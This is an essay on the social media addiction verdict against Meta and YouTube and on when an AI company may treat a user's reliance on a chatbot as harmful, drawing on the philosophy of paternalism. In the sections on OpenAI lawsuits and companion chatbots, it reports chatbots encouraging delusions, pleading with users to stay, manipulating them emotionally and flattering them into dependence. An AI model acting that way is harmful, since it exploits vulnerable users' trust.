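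Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that jurors did not find Zuckerberg credible. Their distrust could reasonably affect their view of what Meta knew, but it has little bearing on what made Kaley ill. One juror said of the companies, "We wanted them to feel it," but the foreman said the jurors had tried to keep their emotions out of it. The two dissenters and the long deliberation suggest the jury did not simply give in to sympathy, and Lanier had expected a larger award.

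Her lawyers' best answer to the charge of hindsight was a set of documents that Meta's staff had written years earlier. In one, staff wrote that the way to "win big" with teenagers was to attract them as "tweens", just before their teens. According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps. These two documents show that Meta wanted very young users and knew that children below its age limit were returning, but not that it knew it was making them ill. Lanier argued in closing that other internal documents did show this.

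Zuckerberg asked the jury why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. But Kaley argued that she kept using a product that was hurting her.

Proof that a company knew of a danger does not show that the danger harmed a particular person. The documents bear on questions 3 and 4, but questions 2 and 7 depended on Kaley's own history, where the evidence was more open to dispute. The jury also could not learn from one girl's history, however well documented, how many other children the same features had harmed.

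### Why there is still no diagnosis

In a 2026 *Nature* article quoted in Briefly's *Is social media addictive?*, the researcher Dar Meshi explained why there is still no formal diagnosis of social media addiction. Most studies find correlations and cannot show causes, and researchers still disagree about how to measure the condition and where to set the threshold. Effects also vary with the kind of use. Studies have linked posting, commenting and messaging, but not passive scrolling, to well-being. Kaley posted constantly, which is one of the healthier habits by that measure, so her case shows how little we can learn about one person from an average.

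Meshi does not deny that people come to harm, and the article mentions case evidence linking excessive use to job loss, relationship problems and academic failure. According to Neuroscience News' *Is Social Media Addiction a Clinical Reality?*, the article also argues that treating heavy use as an illness too early could lead doctors to diagnose healthy people, and that policymakers should require companies to share anonymised data.

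This is compatible with the verdict. Doctors need diagnostic criteria that work for millions of patients, whereas a jury has to decide whether one company's carelessness hurt one person. The court can't postpone that decision until the research is finished. But the gaps in the research do weaken the verdict on causation, because the jurors couldn't check Kaley's account against settled science on how social media usually affects teenagers.

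The verdict is therefore weak evidence that social media addiction is a disorder, and Instagram could be unsafe even though the condition has no official diagnosis. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also treats these as separate questions. It adds that listing the condition in a diagnostic manual would settle who pays for treatment but not the science. Some clinicians may not need a new entry. *Engineered Addiction* (Kuntz, 2026) notes that social media use might fit an existing ICD category, "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours", though the evidence has gaps.

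The word "addiction" may itself do some harm. Fortune describes surveys by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood in which people who called their Instagram use an addiction felt stuck and less confident that they could change. Anderson and Wood still wanted companies to alter their platforms so that people could regain control. A negligence claim can push companies to make such changes without calling the use an addiction, although Kaley's lawyers used the word freely.

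### New trial refused, appeals filed

Meta and YouTube asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, for a new trial or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict. She refused a new trial on 9 June (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). The companies relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kuhl held that the law does not cover the companies' own design choices. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform".

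The judge had told the jurors to separate the platforms' design from the content on them. They could not hold a company liable for allowing or recommending other people's content, according to an article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) that criticises the verdict. The line is hard to draw, because an endless feed holds people's attention only if it contains something they want to see, and a girl who compares her face with other people's is reacting partly to their photographs. Her use of the filters and notifications fits better with the claim that the design caused harm.

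Meta filed its notice of appeal in early July and YouTube filed on 13 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta argues that the claim violates the constitutional protection of free speech. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) that the companies had some strong grounds for appeal and that the verdicts "might be reduced or wiped away entirely".

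### The cases that never reached a jury

Kaley's case was a bellwether, a test case that lawyers use to judge what similar claims are worth. In June more than 3,300 such suits were pending in California's state courts and around 2,400 in a federal court there. None of the next few test cases produced a verdict.

- In May a Kentucky school district settled with all four companies before the first federal trial. It had sought more than $60 million for a 15-year programme to deal with the effects of social media on its pupils, according to Fortune (2026).
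- In July a Florida teenager known as R.K.C. dropped his case against Meta days before trial. He had settled with the other three companies, but Meta said it paid him nothing, the Daily Journal reported.
- During jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, Meta settled on 30 October. Snap, the last defendant, had settled by 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The two plaintiffs had blamed the platforms for depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

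One jury's view of one plaintiff therefore strongly influences thousands of other people's claims. The companies may have settled because they feared another jury, but R.K.C.'s withdrawal suggests that Meta did not think every plaintiff would win.

State governments obtained much more. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to $17 billion, ending a federal trial in Oakland over features that the states said hooked children (Ortutay and Chan, for the Associated Press). Of this, $12.1 billion is guaranteed, and the rest depends on YouTube and TikTok making similar deals (TechSpot). Teenagers' accounts will have a combined limit of two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, which only a parent can lift. The limit applies to every teenager, so Meta does not have to work out who is addicted.

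A default limit may also work better than a suggestion. During the trial, the states accused Mosseri of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app, although very few of them used it (Michigan Public, 2026). The settlement does not set a legal standard of care outside the participating states, and individuals and schools can still sue, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

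### Suing over a chatbot

AI companies have begun to face similar claims. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

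The states' claims are closer to New Mexico's case against Meta than to Kaley's. The day before her verdict, a jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. A state that sues over false safety claims can focus on what the company told the public, and does not have to reconstruct one child's life.

Suppose that Ana loses her job after eight months of talking to a chatbot until three in the morning, and sues the company for negligence. She would have to identify a careless design choice, such as making the chatbot plead with users not to leave, and show that it was a substantial factor in what happened to her, but she would not need a diagnosis. The company would point to her break-up, as Meta pointed to Kaley's home, and to Ana being an adult. Section 230 might protect the company less, since it mainly shields platforms from liability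 for what other people write, and the chatbot generates its own text.

Her lawyers would also ask what the company knew. A developer that estimates how many of its users are emotionally reliant, as OpenAI does, creates evidence of what it knew. A company that avoided studying its users, which a cautious legal department might consider safer, could still lose, because the Los Angeles jurors also had to consider what each company *should* have known.

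## When a company may treat a user's reliance as harmful

Jurors judge harm that has already happened, but an AI company has to judge people's reliance while they are still using its chatbot, and it knows much less about their lives than a court does. Ana's case mixes reliance for work with reliance for companionship, so three more invented users illustrate them separately.

- Farid, a programmer, spends nine hours a day directing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself. During outages he is irritable and gets little done. He once resolved to write code by hand on Fridays, but gave up after a month because he fell behind his colleagues. His work is good and he sees his friends.
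- Joan, a library assistant, talks to a chatbot for an hour each night. Over the past year she has dropped her friends and missed eleven days of work, usually after lying awake thinking about the conversation. When the service was down one evening, she was disappointed, went to bed early and got to work on time. She has never tried to cut down.
- Owen has had poor sight and an unreliable memory since a stroke. An AI assistant reads him his post, keeps track of his pills and talks him through cooking. During an outage he panicked and missed a dose. He tried to manage without it for a weekend to please his daughter, and could not. With it, he lives alone and has visitors most days.

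### Six criteria and three people

| Criterion | Farid | Joan | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Nine hours a day | One hour a day | All day |
| Distress on losing access | Irritable | Disappointed | Panics |
| Functioning without it | Poor at work | Better than usual | Very poor |
| Functioning with it | Good | Poor | Good, given his stroke |
| Failed attempts to cut down | Yes | None | Yes |
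| Endorsement | Glad of it | Glad of it | Glad of it |

Time spent, distress, functioning without the product and failed attempts to cut back all flag Farid and Owen, who are doing well, and miss Joan. Asking whether users endorse their own reliance flags none of the three. Only a measure of how well people function while using the product flags Joan and not the other two. These cases are invented, so they can't show how common such mismatches are, but none of them is unusual.

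A reminder after two hours of continuous use, like the one in China's rules, would interrupt Owen all day and never reach Joan. Distress is little better than hours of use as a sign of harmful reliance. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who had a panic attack on waking to find the site down, but notes that outages did not upset everyone. Owen's panic might look the same to a company, but he was afraid of getting his pills wrong.

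Sharma and colleagues rated reliance by what happens when the AI is unavailable. Joan copes without it, so she might well score "none", although the rating also depends on whether a user's other support has collapsed. Owen would probably score "severe". The rating instructions treat dependence as worse when the stakes are higher, so relying on the assistant for his pills would raise his score. The study does not treat reliance itself as harm, but a company that used such ratings to decide whom to restrict would restrict Owen before Joan.

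Failed attempts to cut down are evidence of impaired control only if habit was the sole obstacle. Farid and Owen faced other obstacles, since Farid's colleagues kept using the agent and Owen's eyesight did not improve.

Functioning with the product is the most useful of the six, but a company could easily misread it. Owen has no job and seldom goes out, so he might score below Joan on a questionnaire about work and social life. The company should instead compare how he functions with the assistant to how he would function without it or with a better one. Joan's troubles may also have another cause, such as depression. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which examines cases of people with AI companions, finds that emotional dependence may occur alongside harm to relationships, which leaves open whether one causes the other. Joan's good morning after the outage suggests that the chatbot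 is causing her troubles, but one morning is weak evidence.

Farid's good work today also does not guarantee good work in the future. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a review of the risks to individual users, reports that AI may speed up the decay of experts' skills. The six criteria do not cover misplaced trust, which *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) also discusses. If Farid approves code he no longer reads, the criteria will not reveal the problem until something breaks.

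### Mill's unsafe bridge

Even if the company is right that Joan's evenings are bad for her, it still needs a reason to interfere. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good is a reason to argue with him, persuade him or plead with him, but never to force him. By this standard, the company may tell Joan what it has noticed and urge her to ring a friend, but it may not lock her out for her own sake.

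The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments in Mill against interfering with people for their own good. The first is that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do, so outsiders usually interfere wrongly. Since outsiders are sometimes right, this creates only a presumption against interfering. H. L. A. Hart, whom Dworkin quotes, thought that Mill gave everyone "the psychology of a middle-aged man whose desires are relatively fixed", which does not fit well with someone confiding every night in a program that adapts to her. Mill's second argument is that choosing for oneself is valuable even when the choice is unwise, so statistics about lonely users cannot refute it.

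Dworkin uses "paternalism" for interference with a person's liberty that appeals only to that person's own good. He accepts it where rational people would agree to it in advance as insurance against their own weaknesses. They might agree to it for decisions that are dangerous and hard to reverse, decisions made under extreme pressure, and dangers that people know about but do not fully appreciate. He notes that learning chess is also hard to reverse, because good players won't easily give it up, but it does not threaten their whole way of life. Farid resembles the chess player, but Joan may be in more danger.

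In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Joel Feinberg argues that whether others may interfere with a choice depends on how voluntary it is. Compulsion, misinformation, excitement, clouded judgment and immaturity all make a choice less voluntary. In an example he borrows from Mill, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. An officer may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. If he hears about the danger and still wants to cross, the officer must let him go. Philosophers call this view soft paternalism. It permits interference only when a choice is substantially involuntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is.

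Feinberg applies this to a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient wrongly thinks the drug is safe, refusing him overrides only his ignorance. If he understands the risk and says the pleasure is worth it, the state should not stop him, unless the risk is so extreme that hardly anyone in his right mind would take it. Joan could be like either patient. If she blames her absences on migraines, the company could show her that the absences follow her longest conversations. But she may have decided that her friends were dull and her job was not worth getting up for. Feinberg thinks many normal people voluntarily smoke despite the cancer it may cause decades later, and losing one's friends seems closer to that than to taking poison. He would constantly confront smokers with the medical facts but not ban cigarettes. A company that followed him could be equally blunt with Joan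 but could not cut her off.

Feinberg and Dworkin wrote mainly about paternalism by the state, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines it as interference by a state or an individual, such as a husband who hides sleeping pills from his depressed wife. A company might answer that it can choose its customers and that Joan can go elsewhere. That is a fair answer to someone who demands that it keep a feature forever. It is weaker when the company singles Joan out because of what it has inferred about her state of mind, and it offers little help to Owen, whose daily routine depends on one company's product.

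### Wanting to want it

People can choose something and still wish they didn't want it. Harry Frankfurt based his 1971 account of free will on this fact. He distinguished desires to do something from desires about which of those desires to act on, and illustrated the difference with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want to act on his craving. He can say, in a passage Rostbøll quotes, that what moves him is "a force other than his own". The wanton does not care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. Frankfurt thought the willing addict takes the drug freely but lacks free will, because he would crave it whether or not he approved.

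So Joan's endorsement would show that she spends her evenings this way willingly, but not that she could stop. Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues' exclusion for willing choices has the same problem. If Joan told the chatbot that she hated coming back each night, the company would have a much better reason to help, because it would be helping her do what she already wanted. Dworkin sees no theoretical problem with restricting a smoker who wants to stop but lacks the willpower. He does see a practical problem, because a general rule also restricts smokers who don't want to stop.

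Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu reject the assumption that addicts have lost control of themselves. The University at Buffalo's *Savulescu and Foddy* summarises their "liberal account" as the view that addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites, and that nobody knows whether addicts value anything more than satisfying them. If they are right, even Joan's broken resolutions might show only that she kept changing her mind.

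A person's wish to stop a habit can also be less their own than the habit is. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman imagined a woman brought up to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she did not have this disobedient feeling. Her reluctance seems more her own than her wish to be rid of it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* reports that some users of companion chatbots feared others would think them morally lesser, and judged themselves harshly. If Joan wanted to quit only because her sister sneered at her, she would sound like an unwilling addict but would not be one.

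### The fox and the grapes

People also come to approve of whatever they are left with. In La Fontaine's fable, a fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are unripe. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls this an adaptive preference. The fox's indifference cannot justify keeping the grapes from him, since he is indifferent only because he could not have them. Joan may likewise have decided that her friends were dull after they stopped ringing. Approval given during a conversation deserves similar suspicion, since Claude's users gave more positive ratings to the conversations most likely to distort their judgment.

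But nearly everyone adapts to circumstances, and Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few writers are willing to disregard preferences formed this way. Owen loved driving and no longer minds that he can't, and it would be absurd to tell him that he is deceiving himself. Even if Joan's approval is unreliable, it doesn't follow that the company's disapproval is reliable. The company also couldn't justify cutting her off by pointing to her gratitude a year later, because by then she might have adapted to doing without.

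Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, gives a way to distinguish the fox from Owen. Colburn holds that people decide for themselves what is valuable if they would endorse it on reflection and nothing covert has shaped that reflection. An influence is covert when it could not explain the preference if the person knew about it. In one example, a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. Anyone who learns of the trick must either find another reason to want ice cream or disown the desire. Similarly, the fox could not go on believing that the grapes were sour if he knew why he believed it. Someone who knowingly lowers her ambitions to fit her options can keep them, because she already knows why she has them.

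A company could apply this test by telling Joan how often the chatbot agrees with her, what its designers trained it to do when she says goodnight, and which conversations came before her missed mornings. If she still preferred her evenings as they were, that would be good evidence that the preference was hers. Talking it over with the chatbot would be a poor way to find out. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) points out that thinking things through with an AI can feel free from social pressure even while the system reinforces what the person already believes. Joan may also never have decided to rely on the chatbot, which would leave her no decision to review. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) dispute the common assumption that people who get emotional support from AI are lonely and seek it out on purpose. If she began by asking for recipes, she approved of the habit only after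 it had formed.

Suppose Owen's council withdrew his carer and he now says he prefers the assistant. *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* (Begon, 2020) distinguishes irrational preferences, which are a poor guide to a person's interests, from preferences that are only a poor guide to just policy. Owen may be right that the assistant is the best option he has, so the company has no reason to treat his preference as a symptom of disorder. But the council still cannot use it to prove that he needs no carer.

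### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind*, would go further in Owen's defence. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he and Inga each hear of an exhibition, Otto looks up the museum's address in his notebook and walks there, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory, because the information plays the same role in both cases. They say four features make this plausible: Otto always consults the notebook, can easily get at it, trusts what it contains, and accepted the information when he wrote it down.

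If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, taking it away is more like injuring him than like ending a service. Clark and Chalmers say that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Owen's assistant has the first three features but may lack the fourth. Otto wrote his notebook himself, whereas the assistant can tell Owen things he never accepted, and its maker can change it overnight. These differences make the assistant less clearly part of Owen's mind, but they give the company more reason to be careful when it updates or withdraws the product.

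The extended mind argument does not show that reliance is good for someone. Clark and Chalmers allow that one partner in a very interdependent couple could store beliefs for the other, and such couples can be unhappy. If Joan trusts the chatbot's memory of her life more than her own, cutting her off would do more damage than if she didn't, even if relying on it harms her.

### How much evidence each step needs

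Dworkin puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict people for their own good. Adapting a maxim of criminal law, he writes that it is "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". This gives a rough rule for a company deciding whether to intervene with a group of flagged users. Let *p* be the share of flagged users who need the intervention, *b* the good it does each of them, and *c* the harm it does each user who doesn't need it. Intervening is worthwhile only if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means *p* must exceed *c* / (*b* + *c*). Taken literally, Dworkin's maxim implies that *c* is at least twice *b*, so at least two flags in three must be right. If the intervention is a reminder, and a needless one does a twentieth as much harm as a useful one does good, only about one flag in twenty must be right.

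The detector in the earlier example, with 11% of its flags correct, could justify the reminder but nothing as strong as a restriction. Even the version that was right about nine times in ten detected only emotional reliance. Before restricting a user, a company would also need to know that the reliance was harming her and that she had not freely chosen it. General research cannot provide that knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on AI companions as mixed, with some studies linking heavy use to loneliness and dependence and others finding less loneliness or no measurable effect.

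| Step | What a mistake costs the user | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | A moment's irritation | A long session, and an off switch |
| Change of tone | A manner she liked, and perhaps her trust | A pattern over many conversations, which it explains to her |
| Refusal | Help with that request | Good reason to expect harm from that request |
| Restricted account | Something she may need every day | Serious harm, an involuntary choice, milder steps that failed, and human review |
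| Call to a relative | Her privacy, which she cannot get back | Danger to life, or permission given beforehand |

A reminder hardly counts as interference, since Dworkin does not regard giving people information as paternalism. Even so, Owen should be able to switch it off.

A company can easily justify changing its chatbot's tone for everyone, for instance to reduce flattery, but it is harder to justify changing it for Joan alone. If the company secretly made the chatbot duller to wean her off it, she would lose interest without knowing why, which is the kind of influence Colburn objects to. The company would have to tell her, even if that made the method less effective.

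A chatbot can base a refusal on the request instead of on a judgment about the person. It might decline to write Joan's sick note after a late night but still talk to her. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) warns that overriding users' requests erodes their trust and that overly strict replies lead them to give up or find workarounds, but that simply complying neglects a duty of care. How the chatbot refuses also matters. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), instructions to acknowledge the person's need, explain the problem and suggest an alternative raised scores for refusal quality by 28.1%. The scores measure how well replies fit psychological criteria, not whether anyone felt better.

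Restricting an account needs far more justification, unless the user asks for it. Some users do want limits, and one person quoted in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) proposed usage caps and clear notices. Dworkin's model for such requests is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. Joan could set a limit in the morning that still applies at midnight. She should be able to lift it after a day's delay, since Odysseus was tied up only temporarily. If the user hasn't asked for a limit, the company should try every milder measure first. Dworkin requires the least restrictive alternative even when it is expensive, so the company cannot use the cost of having a person review each case as an excuse.

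If the company calls a relative, it reveals what Joan said in confidence, and the relative may be someone she was complaining about. Missed work is not nearly serious enough to justify that. If her life were in danger, waiting to find out whether she was acting voluntarily could do more harm than breaching her privacy, as in Mill's example of the unsafe bridge.

### Who is fit to decide

A clinician, a standards body such as the World Health Organization, a legislature, a court, the company and Joan herself all have some claim to decide whether her reliance is harmful. Their claims are stronger or weaker depending on how well they know her, whether they profit from the answer, whether anyone can hold them to account, and whether she has agreed to let them decide.

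| | Knowledge of Joan | Independence from profit | Accountability | Her consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | Best on her feelings, weaker on their causes | Yes | She bears the consequences | Yes |
| Clinician | Good after an interview | Mostly | Licensing boards and courts | Yes, if she seeks help |
| Standards body | None | Varies with funders and members | Weak | None |
| Legislature | None | Exposed to lobbying | Elections and courts | Indirect, through voting |
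| Court | Detailed, but after the harm | Yes | Appeals | Yes, if she sues |
| Company | Her conversations only | None | Regulators and courts | A click on the terms of service |

The company does badly on everything except knowledge, and its knowledge is limited to what Joan types. It has every word she typed at midnight but doesn't know whether she rang her sister at lunch. A clinician who interviews her can ask. Clinicians are fallible too, as their disagreements over ChatGPT's replies showed, but Joan can get a second opinion or stop going.

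How much each test matters depends on the decision. Lawmakers can forbid all chatbots to beg users to stay without knowing anything about Joan, and voters can remove those lawmakers. Dworkin thought that consent to elected government could cover limited measures of this sort, though he also warned of the "ignorance, ill-will and stupidity available to the lawmakers". Someone who has examined Joan should decide whether she is ill, using criteria that a standards body has published. Joan should decide whether her evenings are worth what she gives up for them, so long as the choice is really hers. A court can compensate her if a company's carelessness has hurt her, but only after the harm is done.

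The company can therefore tell Joan what it sees, offer her limits, and refuse particular requests. Except in an emergency, it needs somebody independent to check its judgment before it goes further against her wishes. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes making chatbots fiduciaries, which would have to put a user's interests above keeping her engaged and would act as advisers, not moral authorities. That would improve the company's motives, but it would still know too little about her life.

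### Why a company cannot stay neutral

An AI company decides how warmly its chatbot speaks, what it remembers, and how it responds when someone wants to leave. These choices affect how much people rely on the chatbot, so the company has a weaker case than the maker of Otto's notebook for judging nobody and leaving reliance to its customers.

Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their AI companions told them they were needed and made love conditional on users' effort. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. When another woman's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. A *Psychiatric Times* commentary (2026) argues that better memory, which OpenAI's chief executive has called the most important advance in AI, will deepen emotional dependence. It adds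 that companions can relieve loneliness in people who are isolated or housebound.

Tone may have a similar effect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a personal problem with an AI over eight exchanges. The paper concludes that flattery from AI makes people more dependent on it and weakens their prosocial intentions. But the researchers told the non-flattering version to regard the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some of the effect may come from how people react to criticism.

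*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, because they can monitor how people use the product and keep some control over it after release. A company therefore has a duty to correct its own conduct, but that duty doesn't entitle it to manage Joan's. For example, it can stop its chatbot from pleading with users to stay without taking anything away from Farid and Owen.

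Some adults do want a companion that says it misses them. A rule against this would restrict the makers to protect users who could avoid the harm themselves. Dworkin calls this "impure" paternalism and suspects it may need stronger reasons than restricting people for their own good. A company could leave the behaviour off by default and let adults turn it on after reading what it does. If Joan turned it on, she would at least know why the chatbot had started saying it missed her.
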